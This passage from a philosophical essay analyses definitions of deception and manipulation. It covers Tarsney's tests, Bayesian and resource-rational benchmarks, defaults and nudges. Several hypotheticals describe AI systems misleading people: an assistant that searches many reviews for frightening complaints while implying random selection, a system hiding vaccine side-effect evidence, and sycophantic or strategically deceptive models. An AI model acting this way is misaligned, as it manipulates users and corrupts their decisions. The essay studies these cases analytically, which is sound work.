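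The semi-ideal person "endorses" a belief or choice if she regards it as "rational or otherwise appropriate in her actual circumstances". This makes her an advisor to the actual person. Tarsney used an ideal exemplar in an earlier version of the paper, but dropped it because an idealized person may have very different reasons for acting than the actual person does. For example, if the actual Mara asks whether to buy now or read the repair records first, the informed Mara can advise her to read them, even though the informed Mara doesn't need to read them again.

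It is less clear what endorsing a belief involves. Suppose the records would convince Mara that half of these laptops fail. Looking back, she might say that 20% was a rational estimate given how little evidence she had seen, and also that 50% was the estimate she needed. Tarsney's worked example uses the probability the person would assign under semi-ideal conditions, which for Mara is 50%. If we instead used the estimate that was rational on her limited evidence, his test would be much more like the response version.

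In that example, a listener gives a claim probability *p* but would give it a higher probability *q* under semi-ideal conditions. A statement misleads her if it tends to lower her estimate, or if it raises it so far beyond *q* that she ends up further away than she began. For more complicated questions Tarsney suggests a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, such as Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a yes-or-no question, one form of it is

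q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The result is zero when *p* and *q* are equal. It becomes very large when *p* is almost zero and *q* is not, so it heavily penalizes treating a real possibility as almost impossible.

The choice of measure can change the verdict. Suppose the informed Mara would put the chance of failure at 10%, and a salesman's assurances lower the actual Mara's estimate from 20% to 1%. In percentage points, he has brought her slightly closer to the informed estimate, from 10 points away to 9. But the divergence rises from about 0.04 to 0.14, so by that measure he has misled her. Swapping *p* and *q* in the formula changes the numbers but not the verdict. The divergence seems the better measure here, because someone who thinks a failure is nearly impossible may not back up her files.

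Distance is harder to define for choices, so Tarsney ranks the person's choice against the one she would have made if the speaker had said nothing. A statement is manipulative if it tends to make her choose something that, from the semi-ideal position, she would regard as worse for her in her actual circumstances. At a 50% chance of failure, Mara's expected loss is $150, so on money alone buying the $90 warranty is better than not buying it, and the story doesn't count as manipulative. At 15%, her expected loss is $45, so buying the warranty is worse unless peace of mind is worth more than another $45 to her.

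Peace of mind also makes it matter which circumstances the advisor considers. If the story has left Mara frightened, a kind advisor might well tell her to buy the warranty and stop worrying. The assistant would then avoid the charge of manipulation because it had succeeded in frightening her. To avoid this, the advisor should consider Mara as she was before she read the story.

### Objections to Tarsney's definitions

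One objection to Tarsney's definition is that it can count an honest mistake as deception. Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, gives the example of Mary, whose phone shows the wrong date. She tells her friend John that it is Tuesday, he laughs, and she convinces him by showing him the phone. It is actually Monday. John would not have believed her under semi-ideal conditions, so her statement was deceptive under the definition, even though she believed it. A chatbot can mislead a user just as innocently if it has picked up from internet forums the false idea that a seahorse emoji exists.

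Berger (2026), a conference abstract with the same title, likewise objects that behavioural definitions miss what is strategic about deception. Thormann adds that Tarsney's definition covers hallucinations, which are incidental falsehoods in a model's output. It can also cover sycophancy, in which a model agrees with users simply because contradicting them led to poor ratings in training. Thormann would call a system strategically deceptive only if it has internal states that work like a belief that the claim is false and a desire that the listener accept it. A system with such states could adjust its deception to each listener, which would make it more dangerous.

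Thormann acknowledges that Tarsney was defining deceptive statements, and agrees with him that a persuasive system can be dangerous whatever its internal states. The objection is therefore strongest when we accuse the speaker of something. John needs someone to correct his mistake whether or not Mary lied, but she didn't exploit him.

The restriction to available information causes a different problem. Suppose published records suggest that 15% of Mara's laptops fail, but an engineer at the factory has just discovered a faulty part that will break in most of them. She warns Mara, whose estimate rises to 60%. The engineer is right, but her warning has moved Mara away from the estimate that the public evidence supports. On a literal reading, the warning is therefore deceptive, unless it counts as available information. Brandt's theory has the same weakness because it also relies on publicly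 accessible evidence.

Tarsney's decision not to assume good reasoning also creates a problem. The man who trusts his family's herbal remedy might read every published trial, think about them for a month and still believe in it. If a doctor's account of one good trial shakes his confidence, it moves him away from the belief he would endorse, so it counts as deceptive under Tarsney's definition. Requiring the man to reason well would solve this, but then someone would have to decide what good reasoning is, which Tarsney was trying to avoid.

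The hardest cases for Tarsney are those in which a trick leads people to beliefs they would endorse. The AI system that hides evidence of a vaccine's side effects is an example. Many people would conclude that the vaccine is generally safe if they saw all the evidence and had time to consider it. Hiding some of the evidence moves them towards that conclusion, so by Tarsney's definition the system hasn't deceived them on this question. The trick still counts as deception for people who would reach a different conclusion, and it may also count as deception about a narrower question, such as whether the vaccine can cause fever. But under this definition, hiding evidence isn't deceptive in itself. Tarsney criticized objective standards for allowing this sort of concealment, and judging the result by a subjective standard doesn't fully prevent it.

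### When the two versions disagree

Tarsney's definitions use the outcome version of the test. He contrasts them with Kenton and colleagues' definition, under which manipulation can consist of bypassing a person's rational deliberation. Akbulut and colleagues also define manipulation by how it works. Tarsney objects that a listener may harmlessly bypass deliberation by believing a very trustworthy source, and that an AI might use intuitions and mental shortcuts to lead people to wise choices. He thinks we should ask whether people reach beliefs and choices they would endorse on informed reflection.

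The response version avoids part of this objection. It doesn't require Mara to deliberate over every message, only that her change of mind match the one a careful version of her would make. If she knows a source has an excellent record, careful reasoning would also lead her to trust it. A mental shortcut also passes the test if it gives the answer careful thought would have given. The two versions disagree when a speaker leads someone to the right answer through an error, or when good reasoning leads to the wrong answer.

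The following cases all begin with Mara estimating a 20% chance of failure. Her informed estimate is the one she would reach under semi-ideal conditions.

| What Mara hears | Her new estimate | Informed estimate | Outcome version | Response version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vivid story about a model with a common defect | 60% | 50% | Pass | Fail |
| The same story about an ordinary model | 60% | 15% | Fail | Fail |
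| An honest report that five laptops all lasted | 13% | 30% | Fail | Pass |
| A convincing lie about repair records | 55% | 15% | Fail | Pass |
| An accurate account of the repair records | 15% | 15% | Pass | Pass |

When the laptop model has a common defect, the story moves Mara's estimate from 30 points below the informed estimate to 10 points above it. But a careful Mara who had read only the story would hardly have changed her estimate, since she already knew that a laptop could fail. The actual Mara would have raised her estimate just as much if the model had been very reliable.

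In the opposite case, a friend who runs a small office tells her that the firm bought five of these laptops three years ago and all of them still work. Mara knows he hasn't picked out the good ones, so she reasonably lowers her estimate to 13%. Published records of thousands of machines would have convinced her that 30% of them fail. At that rate, about one in six groups of five laptops would have no failures, so the friend's good luck was ordinary, but it gave Mara misleading evidence. She began 10 points from the informed estimate and is now 17 points away, although neither of them did anything wrong.

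The words "tends to" in Tarsney's definition don't excuse the friend under the outcome version. The definition applies to statements, and the statement that all five laptops lasted will tend to mislead Mara whenever she hears it. Honest reports from small offices do tend to improve people's estimates, since some will be too high and others too low. But to excuse the friend on that basis, we would have to judge his practice of reporting his experience honestly, whatever it was, instead of this particular statement.

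A lie can pass the response version for a similar reason. Suppose the shop has always been honest with Mara, and an employee shows her a forged repair record in which 55% of the laptops fail. She has no reason to suspect a forgery, and any careful person with her evidence would believe the record. Her reasoning is sound, so the employee has deceived her without exploiting a bias, and we can't detect the deception with the response version alone.

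Selective evidence can have the same effect. Suppose the assistant shows Mara 20 genuine complaints and leads her to think it chose them at random from 40 reviews, when it had searched 100,000 reviews to find them. A careful reasoner in her position would also take the complaints seriously, so the mistake in her estimate comes from what the assistant hid. But a careful reasoner who knew how the assistant chose the complaints would discount them. If Mara knew this and gave them the same weight anyway, the assistant would be relying on her failure to discount them.

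### Why the response version must hold information fixed

If both versions of the test use the same idealized person, the response version can reject good advice. In the outcome version, the idealized Mara has seen everything available about laptop failures. Suppose we use her in the response version too, and an honest, competent technician correctly tells her that this model has a weak hinge. The actual Mara raises her estimate from 20% to 35%, but the idealized Mara already knows about the hinge and doesn't change hers, so the technician's advice fails the test.

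If the idealized person has all the available information, a message containing only that information wouldn't change their mind, because they would already have taken it into account. Any such message that changed the actual person's mind would therefore seem to exploit a bias. Teachers would fail this test most often, because their students learn the most from them. The test can't distinguish reasoning from bias because it treats ignorance as irrationality.

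The mistake resembles the one that Smith and Tubert find in the exemplar model. A fully informed person has no reason to look anything up, or to change her mind when someone tells her a relevant fact. In both cases, the actual person has a good reason to respond because she needs information, and the idealization removes that need.

The response version must therefore give the idealized Mara the same message, evidence and starting beliefs that the actual Mara had, including what she knew about the speaker. The idealized Mara can have more time and make fewer mistakes, but she can't have read the repair records unless the actual Mara had. When the test concerns a choice, she should also keep the actual Mara's basic wants, as Tubert's advisor does. Otherwise we might mistake an unusual taste for an error.

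The idealized Mara should also have only the information about the message that the actual Mara was shown. If the idealized Mara knew that the assistant had searched 100,000 reviews to find its 20 complaints, she would discount them for a reason that the actual Mara didn't have. The test would then count a missing fact as an error in Mara's reasoning. But the idealized Mara may still notice something that the actual Mara saw and overlooked, such as a line on the screen explaining how the assistant chose the complaints.

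Tarsney's conditions can't serve this purpose if we only remove the information requirement. The idealized Mara would then have her original evidence, the story and a weekend to think about it. She might spend the weekend imagining broken laptops and still estimate 60% on Monday. Tarsney doesn't assume that people deliberate well, so we couldn't use his conditions to show that she had made an error. The response version needs a standard of good reasoning from limited evidence, and probability theory can supply part of one for numerical estimates like Mara's. Needing such a standard makes the response version more open than Tarsney's test to disputes about what is rational.

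### Which version to use

The outcome version is better for protecting people from bad information. A regulator checking whether a shopping assistant makes customers' estimates of failure rates worse should count the forged records, the selected complaints and the honest errors, since all of them can lead people to waste money. The regulator doesn't need to show that anyone reasoned badly. Semi-ideal conditions are attainable, so researchers can also approximate them and compare people's answers, although Tarsney thinks this would be far too laborious for routine use.

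The response version is the right test of whether someone exploited a bias. Under the outcome version, the assistant would be blameless whenever the laptop happened to be unreliable, and the friend would be at fault because his laptops happened to last. Mara can complain that the assistant used her overreaction to a single story, whatever the repair records show. A complaint about a forged record should appeal to a rule against deception, because her reasoning in that case was good.

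Failing the response version identifies the error that a charge of exploitation depends on, but it doesn't establish exploitation by itself. People can overreact to a message given in good faith, as Mara might if her neighbour told her the same story over dinner. The charge also needs evidence that the message worked because of the error, and that the speaker, or whoever designed the system, used it for that reason or didn't care whether it worked that way.

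## Can the idealized response be calculated?

The response version compares Mara's change of mind with the change a careful reasoner would make after the same message. When the belief is a probability, we can calculate the difference. The arithmetic is short, but it needs several inputs, and reasonable people can choose inputs that lead to opposite verdicts on Mara.

### From a prior to a gap

The calculation starts with the person's prior, the probability she gives a claim before she receives the message. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change probabilities, then gives the ideal posterior, the probability she should hold afterwards. The gap is the difference between the ideal posterior and the probability she actually holds after the message.

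Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Mara's 20% chance of failure is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of receiving this message if the claim is true, divided by the probability of receiving it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the message is no evidence either way.

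Suppose Mara is 1.5 times as likely to come across such a story if her laptop will fail as if it won't. Her odds should then rise from 0.25 to 0.375, a probability of about 27%. Her actual estimate of 60% is odds of 1.5, which would require a likelihood ratio of 6. Her estimate is therefore about 33 percentage points too high, and she gave the story four times the correct ratio of 1.5.

Someone else's broken laptop is evidence about Mara's because both depend on how reliable the model is. Suppose she thinks the model is equally likely to be sound, with 8% of laptops failing, or poor, with 32% failing. Her estimate is then the average, 20%. If the story comes from an owner picked at random, it is four times as likely when the model is poor as when it is sound. The probability that the model is poor should rise from 50% to 80%, and her estimate should rise to 0.8 × 32% + 0.2 × 8%, or about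 27%. With these two hypotheses, no story about another person's laptop could justify an estimate above 32%, so 60% is an error.

But Mara could also arrive at 20% in another way. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the model has a defect that breaks 60% of the machines, and that otherwise none fail. A single genuine failure would prove the defect exists, so the right estimate would then be 60%, which is what Mara says. To tell whether she overreacted, we would need to know which failure rates she considered possible, as well as her best guess.

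The purchase needs a separate calculation. The warranty breaks even at a 30% chance of failure, because 30% of $300 is $90. At 27%, Mara's expected loss is about $82, so on money alone a careful Mara still wouldn't buy it, but she would if peace of mind were worth more than about $8 to her. In that case the story would pass the response version for her choice and fail it for her estimate.

One gap doesn't prove a bias, since Mara might have misjudged this story at random. A researcher could show the same story to many people and average their gaps. If some readers react too much and others too little, the errors will tend to cancel out. If the average stays well above zero, the story's effect depends on an error that an assistant can predict and use.

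### What Mara knows about how the assistant chose the story

If the assistant searches 100,000 reviews for a vivid failure, it will find one whether the model is sound or poor. The story's likelihood ratio is then 1, and the ideal estimate stays at 20%. The verdict therefore depends on whether the idealized Mara knows about the search. She knows only what the actual Mara knew, so if the actual Mara reasonably assumed the story was chosen at random, the ideal estimate is 27%.

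We can use the two figures to separate the effects of concealment and bias. Mara ends up 40 points above the estimate she should have held if she had known about the search. Seven of those points come from what the assistant hid, since a careful reader would also have been off by seven. The other 33 come from her overreaction. She could blame the seven points on deception and, if the assistant was relying on her overreaction, the other 33 on exploitation.

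People often have some suspicion of a source without knowing whether it is selecting evidence. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, give a formula for this case. They write the person's trust in the stated source as τ, a number between 0 and 1. For each hypothesis, the person works out the probability of the message as

τ × (its probability if the source is as described) + (1 − τ) × (its probability if it came about in some other way),

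and then applies Bayes' rule as usual. Suppose the other possibility is that the assistant went looking for a failure and was certain to find one. With the hypotheses of 8% and 32%, the ideal estimate is about 25% if Mara's trust is 90%, and only 21% if it is 50%.

The estimate falls so quickly because a story picked at random would usually be about a laptop that worked. Receiving a failure story is therefore a reason to suspect that the assistant went looking for one. Noor and Yang give the example of an email from a work acquaintance asking for money, a request so unlikely that the recipient suspects a scam.

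For someone who trusts a source completely, only the likelihood ratio matters, so making a message ten times rarer under every hypothesis changes nothing. Noor and Yang prove that if people violate this condition but keep the other standard properties of Bayesian updating, they behave exactly like Bayesians who don't fully trust the source. Someone who seems to ignore good evidence may therefore be reasoning well about a source they doubt. In an experiment that Noor and Yang cite, 95% of subjects behaved as though they were not completely confident in how the information was produced.

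An analyst who is free to assume that Mara has any beliefs about the assistant can excuse almost any response. Noor and Yang therefore want a plausible explanation of why a person would hold such beliefs, and they propose incomplete trust. Incomplete trust can't excuse Mara's estimate of 60% if she holds the hypotheses of 8% and 32%, because no belief about the assistant would justify an estimate outside that range.

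### When thinking has a cost

The Bayesian reasoner does all these sums for free, but Mara has limited time and attention. A resource-rational person makes the best use of limited time, attention and computation. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, express this as a choice among the mental strategies that a person's brain can carry out. The best strategy is the one with the highest value of

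expected benefit of the result − expected cost of thinking.

Thinking about a decision takes time and attention that the person could have used for something else. Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution and learning have usually supplied a good shortcut already, and don't suppose that people solve this problem each time they make a decision.

Suppose that one frightening warning in three is about a laptop model with a serious defect, and that 60% of those laptops fail. The other warnings are about ordinary models, of which 20% fail. Mara can tell which kind of model a warning is about, but only by reading it closely. She can ignore the warnings, buy the warranty whenever one frightens her, or read each warning closely and then decide. The table gives the average amount she loses to warranties and failures, first with this mix of warnings and then with one in which sellers have made warnings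 about defective models rarer.

| Mara's policy | One warning in three is serious | One warning in ten is serious |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the warning | $100 | $72 |
| Buy the warranty when frightened | $90 | $90 |
| Read closely, then decide | $70 + cost of thinking | $63 + cost of thinking |

When one warning in three is serious, close reading is best if it costs Mara less than $20. If ten minutes of attention costs her $5, buying out of fear is a mistake. If she is shopping with a crying child on her lap, the cost may be more than $20, and buying when frightened becomes her best policy. Whether the same behavior counts as bias or good judgment therefore depends on the assumed cost of thinking.

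When only one warning in ten is serious, buying out of fear is worse than ignoring the warnings, however much effort thinking takes. A shop that has learned to trigger a customer's shortcut can therefore exploit it, even if the shortcut works well in most shops. But Mara may not know she is in such a shop. Lieder and Griffiths allow for this by judging a strategy against what the person has had a chance to learn about their environment. By that standard, a customer who has met mostly honest warnings may be resource-rational even while a dishonest shop takes advantage of her.

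The shop can also make thinking harder, for example with a countdown timer or pages of fine print. If we included that added difficulty in the calculation, we would excuse the shop because it had made careful thought too hard. A fair calculation uses the difficulty Mara would have faced without the timer, for the same reason that Tarsney's advisor should consider her as she was before the story frightened her.

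Some evidence suggests that people save thought in roughly this way. When two options pay off at random, people often choose each about as often as it pays off. If one option pays 70% of the time and the other 30%, matching these rates wins 58% of the time, whereas always choosing the better option wins 70%. Lieder and Griffiths describe a model in which each choice depends on a few mental simulations of what might happen. A single simulation, which produces exactly this matching pattern, is best when carrying out the action takes at most three times as long as simulating it. The model also implies that people should simulate more when the stakes are higher, and in experiments people do move towards always choosing the better option as the payments increase.

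Lieder and Griffiths suggest that a similar account might explain why people overestimate how often extreme events happen. A mind that can consider only a few possibilities may do well to consider the most important ones first. Mara's response to the story could be an example, since a broken laptop matters more to her than another uneventful year. That would explain why she thinks of failures, but not why 60% is the right estimate.

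Lieder and Griffiths propose redefining a cognitive bias as a violation of resource rationality instead of a violation of logic or probability theory. Elsewhere in the same article, they describe their approach as a method for building models of the mind, not as a new standard for judging people. Colombo (2020), in *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality*, accepts the method but not the standard. Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, warns against inferring from the method that people are resource-rational. The evidence so far suggests that people are only partly resource-rational. In one set of planning tasks that Lieder and Griffiths review, people achieved about 86% of the best possible balance between good decisions and time spent, but their planning steps matched the best strategy only about 55% of the time.

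The redefinition is useful for judging influence only if it uses the person's actual limits. Lieder and Griffiths say that a strategy has to be optimal given those limits, and that a researcher can't simply assume limits that make it so. Otherwise we could call Mara rational by supposing that thinking takes her however much effort would make her strategy optimal.

### Defaults as a test case

Researchers have often said that people keep defaults because of inertia, procrastination or inattention. If so, setting a default would exploit those weaknesses. But a default can also convey information, because someone chose it.

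McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006), in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, tested this idea with organ donation and retirement saving. Participants playing the role of policymakers were more likely to make organ donation the default if they were willing to donate their own organs. Other participants inferred that policymakers who made donation the default thought people ought to be donors. *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options*, a preregistered study with 602 Americans, replicated three of the four experiments but didn't repeat the fourth, which tested whether such inferences cause default effects.

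People's inferences about defaults are often correct. In *Default sensitivity in attempts at social influence*, McKenzie, Leong and Sher (2021) assigned students a preference for one of two restaurants and asked them to text a friend about lunch. About 88% proposed their preferred restaurant and invited the friend to object, which made it the default. A default is therefore evidence of what the person who set it wants. It is also evidence of what is good for the person choosing, to the extent that the two people's interests agree.

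In *Incentives and Information as Driving Forces of Default Effects*, Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2015) ran a laboratory experiment that varied how closely default setters' interests matched those of participants. Participants decided whether a set of nine cards contained more red or more black ones. Each had some private information, and so did a default setter, who chose one colour as the default. Some setters earned money when participants answered correctly, while others had interests that partly or wholly conflicted with the participants'.

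The last column of the table, calculated from their results, gives the likelihood ratio the default should have if the setter's own information is right 70% of the time and setters are equally truthful about both colours.

| Setter's interests | Defaults that matched the setter's information | Participants who accepted the default | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully aligned with the participant's | 98% | 90% | 2.2 |
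| Partly aligned | 75% | 74% | 1.5 |
| Misaligned | 56% | 58% | 1.1 |

Suppose a participant's own information is right 60% of the time, which gives odds of 1.5 in favour of the colour it suggests. If a fully aligned setter chooses the other colour, the participant should accept the default, because 2.2 is greater than 1.5. If the setter's interests are misaligned, the participant should reject it. The right response depends on who set the default, as it did with Mara's pension plan and the ticked warranty box.

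Participants adjusted to the setter's interests, but imperfectly. Those with moderately good information followed misaligned defaults somewhat too often, which cost them money. People who scored low on a test of whether they check their first intuitions were more likely to follow a misaligned default that contradicted their own information. The researchers could measure these errors because they had designed the game and knew how good each participant's information was.

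The later paper *Communicating through Defaults* (Altmann, Falk and Grunewald, 2025) found experimentally that people follow defaults more than they follow equally informative advice, which suggests that information doesn't fully explain why people follow defaults. The default's extra effect would be an error under a Bayesian benchmark that considers only the information, but some of it might be justified under a resource-rational benchmark if keeping the default saves effort. *The Double Dividend of Nudges* (Altmann, Grunewald and Radbruch, 2024) provides evidence that such savings are valuable. Participants worked on two tasks at once, and a good default in one also improved their choices in the other by freeing their attention.

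### Levy's argument that nudges give reasons

A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing options or changing what they cost. In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2019) argues that many nudges are implicit recommendations, and that people are reasoning when they take a recommendation into account. Few people would think it irrational to choose a dish because the waiter recommended it, even if they wouldn't have chosen it otherwise. Levy therefore rejects the assumption, often made by both critics and defenders of nudges, that nudges bypass reasoning.

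Levy discusses a study in which lung specialists read about a patient. When asked whether they would order a CT scan, 54% said yes. When told that a colleague in the emergency department had already ordered one, 71% let it go ahead. The researchers attributed the difference to bias because the medical facts were the same. Levy replies that another qualified doctor's decision is also evidence about whether the patient needs a scan.

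We can estimate how good that evidence would have to be. If one doctor's confidence that a scan was needed rose from 54% to 71%, the likelihood ratio would be about 2.1. That would be right for a colleague who is correct about two times in three, both for patients who need a scan and for those who don't. For a colleague who orders scans for nearly everyone, the ratio would be close to 1, and the doctors would have overreacted. Levy is right that the researchers couldn't assume a bias, but we would need the colleague's record to show that the doctors responded correctly.

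Defaults influence people more when they are tired or distracted, which critics take as a sign that defaults rely on mental laziness. Levy replies that a tired person is temporarily less expert and should therefore rely more on other people's advice. This is close to the resource-rational view, in which relying on a good default becomes more attractive as thinking takes more time or effort.

Levy (2017), however, in *Nudges in a post-truth world*, counts a mental process as part of reasoning if it "regularly and reliably supports better deliberation". This standard concerns how the process usually performs, while the response version concerns one person's response to one message. The two can give different results for ballot order, where candidates at the top win a few extra votes because of their position. Levy accepts that position is not a good reason to vote for someone when officials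 draw the order by lot, but he thinks the voters' tendency may still be a reasoning process that has misfired, because people who put an option first are often recommending it. In the response version's calculation, a voter who knows that the order is random should give it a likelihood ratio of 1. If it sways her anyway, she has made an error that someone who controlled the order could exploit.

Levy's standard therefore can't settle a charge of exploitation, because a generally reliable process can still be exploited in a particular case. But he doesn't excuse people who use nudges badly, and he compares a harmful default to a lie, which also works by giving someone a bad reason. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, similarly argues that people can reason well when someone nudges them and still be manipulated, because a designer can rely on their good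 reasoning to lead them where the designer wants. So if the gap is zero, Mara made no error, but the shop that ticked her box may still have manipulated her.

### Recent formal models of manipulation

Several works from 2026 treat manipulation formally or measure its effects, but they don't all define it as a gap between an actual and an ideal response. In *Memory Manipulation* (2026), the manipulated person makes no errors. The manipulator makes it easier to recall memories that favour one conclusion, and the person knows this and allows for it. The attempt can backfire if no such memories come to mind, because the person then infers that they probably don't exist and becomes less confident in the conclusion than before.

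In this model, the manipulator can't change the person's average belief but can change how often it reaches a given level. Suppose Mara thinks a laptop model is equally likely to be sound or poor. She has a memory of one breaking with probability 80% if the model is poor and 40% if it is sound. Without advertising, she recalls such a memory half the time when she has one. An advert makes her recall it every time. Whenever she recalls a failure, her estimate that the model is poor rises to 67%. If nothing comes to mind, it falls to 43% without the advert and to 25% with it. Her average estimate is 50% either way. But with the advert she reaches 67% in 60% of cases instead of 30%, so if that is enough to make her buy a warranty, the advert doubles the chance that she buys one, even though her gap is zero throughout.

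*Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) leaves out belief updating, so its model has no prior or posterior from which to calculate a gap. One player truthfully reveals some of her own future moves, which reduces the possibilities that her opponent considers. In the basic model, she can steer play along any theoretically possible path, and the number of disclosures she needs grows only in proportion to the length of the game, although the number of possible positions grows exponentially.

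Experiments on persuasion by AI measure yet another difference. Akbulut and colleagues asked people to rate their beliefs from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with a model. They compared the changes with those in a control group who read information cards, which also favoured one side. This gives the model's effect relative to the cards, but a careful reasoner might have responded differently to either. To calculate the gap between people's actual responses and the idealized response, researchers would need not only the beliefs before and after, but also a judgement of how strong the evidence in each conversation was.

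### What the modeller has to supply

Researchers can measure some of the inputs directly. They can ask Mara for her prior before she reads the story. They can also ask which failure rates she considers possible and how likely she thinks each one is, although few people will have already thought about this. Inferring these beliefs from her responses to other stories is less reliable, because a large response could come from unusual hypotheses or from poor reasoning.

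The modeller also has to decide what Mara knew about the assistant. A researcher with access to the assistant could ask it about many sound and many poor laptops and count how often it tells a frightening story about each kind. The two rates would give the likelihood ratio for someone who knew how the assistant behaves. For the response version, the researcher would also have to ask Mara how she thought the assistant had chosen the story.

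Costs of thinking are harder to measure. Lieder and Griffiths recommend independent tests of limits such as processing speed and working memory, but say that in practice researchers often estimate these limits by fitting a model to people's behaviour. That could make the test circular. For example, if we choose Mara's cost of thinking to fit her purchase, we can't then use it to show that the purchase was reasonable.

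The modeller must also supply Mara's values, such as what peace of mind is worth to her. Researchers can ask what she would pay for it, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem means that they can't infer its value from her choices alone. The modeller also assumes that her values stay the same, so the gap doesn't cover an influence that changes what she wants.

Even with the facts and options fixed, we may not be able to calculate what Mara would choose on reflection. Ertemel (2026), in *Directional Revision under Two-Horizon Deliberation*, models people who choose once as usual and once after something prompts them to give more weight to one kind of consequence. He doesn't assume that the later choice corrects an error in the earlier one. If Mara ordinarily declines the warranty to save money, a prompt to give money more weight can't make her buy it. If she ordinarily buys it for peace of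 mind, the same prompt could change her choice, but the model doesn't determine whether it will.

When researchers can't determine an input, they can repeat the calculation with every value they consider reasonable and give a verdict only if the results agree. If Mara's only hypotheses are 8% and 32%, her estimate of 60% is too high however much she trusts the assistant. If she might have suspected a defect that breaks 60% of the machines, the calculation can't show that she made a mistake.

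## Do the tests assume the line they are meant to find?

Both kinds of test depend on a judgement about which conditions are good for reflecting or reasoning. Critics object that anyone who makes this judgement has already drawn the line between reasoning and bias, so the tests can't help to find it.

### The circle and the regress

Suppose Mara considers twice whether she should have relied on the assistant's story. At midnight, still picturing the broken laptop, she thinks the story taught her something important. The next morning she thinks that one story should hardly have moved her. We would naturally count the morning's answer because fear distorts judgement, but that assumes fear was distorting hers at midnight, which is what we were using the test to find out.

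The reflective endorsement test relies on the person reflecting well. If that means reflecting without bias, we have to know which responses are biases before we can apply the test. The idealized-reasoner test has the same problem if the idealized Mara is someone who makes no errors, since we would need a list of errors to describe her. Christman's definition of autonomy is open to the same objection in two places, because it excludes anything that inhibits reflection and requires the reflection to be minimally rational.

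A test can use some prior knowledge of bias without being circular. If everyone agrees that people reason badly with a high fever, we can ask whether Mara would endorse relying on vivid stories when she has no fever. This uses a known part of the line between reasoning and bias to find another part. The test becomes circular when its conditions already decide the case, as they do if we require Mara to be calm and then ask whether her fear was a good guide.

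The regress charge is a different objection, about where a person's approval gets its authority. Watson (1975) pressed it against Frankfurt in *Free Agency*. A second-order desire is still only a desire, so if Mara's wish to buy the warranty needs her approval before it counts as her own, her approval seems to need approval too, and so on without end. Frankfurt had answered that a person can end the series by identifying decisively with one of her desires. Watson replied that this is arbitrary, because it doesn't explain why the last desire has any special authority.

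Watson instead distinguished what people want from what they value, meaning what they judge to be good or worth doing. Mara doesn't need a desire about her desire if she judges that the warranty isn't worth $90. But judgements about value can also be mistaken or confused, so Watson looks to the ones people would make in a "cool and non-self-deceptive moment". That ends the regress but is open to the charge of circularity, since someone now has to explain why cool moments are better than heated ones and what counts as self-deception.

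### The circle in welfare economics

Economists usually judge what is better for a person by what the person chooses, which is difficult when the choice changes with how the options are framed. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) developed a method for such cases that shows exactly which step requires a judgement about bias.

Suppose a shop offers Mara the warranty on one of two web pages. Both give the same price, terms and odds of failure, but one also has a photograph of a student weeping over a dead laptop. Mara buys the warranty when she sees the photograph and declines it when she doesn't.

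Bernheim and Rangel rank option x above option y, written x P* y, if

the person never chooses y when x is available, under any admissible frame.

An admissible frame is one in which we are willing to treat Mara's choices as evidence of what is good for her.

| Frames we admit | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Both pages | None |
| Plain page only | Declining is better |
| Photograph page only | Buying is better |

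Mara's choices are the same in every row, so the rankings differ only because the lists of admissible frames differ. Bernheim and Rangel take that list as given when they define the ranking. They add that choices alone can't determine which frames belong on it.

The method can still give definite answers when both frames are admissible. Suppose Mara would pay up to $70 for the warranty on the plain page and up to $130 on the page with the photograph. At $50 she buys it on both pages, so buying is better, and at $150 she declines it on both, so declining is better. Her choices differ between the pages only at prices between $70 and $130. If the photograph raised her limit to just $75, they would differ only over a range of $5. Bernheim and Rangel prove a general version of this result: their ranking approaches the standard economic one as the inconsistencies in a person's choices become small.

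Bernheim and Rangel designed P* so that it never overrules a choice made under an admissible frame. If we admit both pages at $90, though, nothing ranks above the warranty Mara bought on the photograph page, and we can't say that the photograph led her to choose badly. An analyst who admits every frame will therefore never find that a frame made anyone worse off. To say that the shop harmed Mara, we need a reason to exclude the photograph page.

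We might ask Mara which page she would rather choose from. Bernheim and Rangel call such a decision a meta-choice, and argue that it is another choice made under some frame. Adding it to the evidence can't produce a ranking where there was none, because that would require excluding one of the original choices. We would then be deciding that her choice between pages has more authority than her choice about the warranty. We could ask her which of those two has more authority, but that starts Watson's regress again. And if she answers while calm, we are relying on her calm judgment to decide whether calm or fear is the better guide.

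We also can't count frames and follow the majority, because a researcher could create a majority either way by making twenty plain pages that differ only in their typeface, or twenty pages with different photographs. Bernheim and Rangel also point out that a rare frame may be the one that helps people choose well, for instance if it is the only one that makes the facts clear.

Bernheim and Rangel favour judging a choice by whether the person understood what she was choosing. American tourists in Britain step in front of cars because they look left for traffic that comes from the right. We don't conclude that they wanted to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude choices like these and look at what the tourists do when they notice the traffic. Evidence that a person misunderstood can come from a test of her knowledge, her own later explanation or even a brain scan. They define a mistake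 as a choice that was made under suspect conditions like these and contradicts choices made under sound ones.

This criterion helps with some versions of Mara's case. If the photograph shows a laptop soaked in coffee, she may wrongly think that the warranty covers spills. We can ask her what it covers, and if she gets it wrong, we have a reason to exclude the page without relying on any view about fear. But suppose she answers every question correctly and still buys on one page and declines on the other. She has understood her options, so this criterion gives no reason to exclude either choice.

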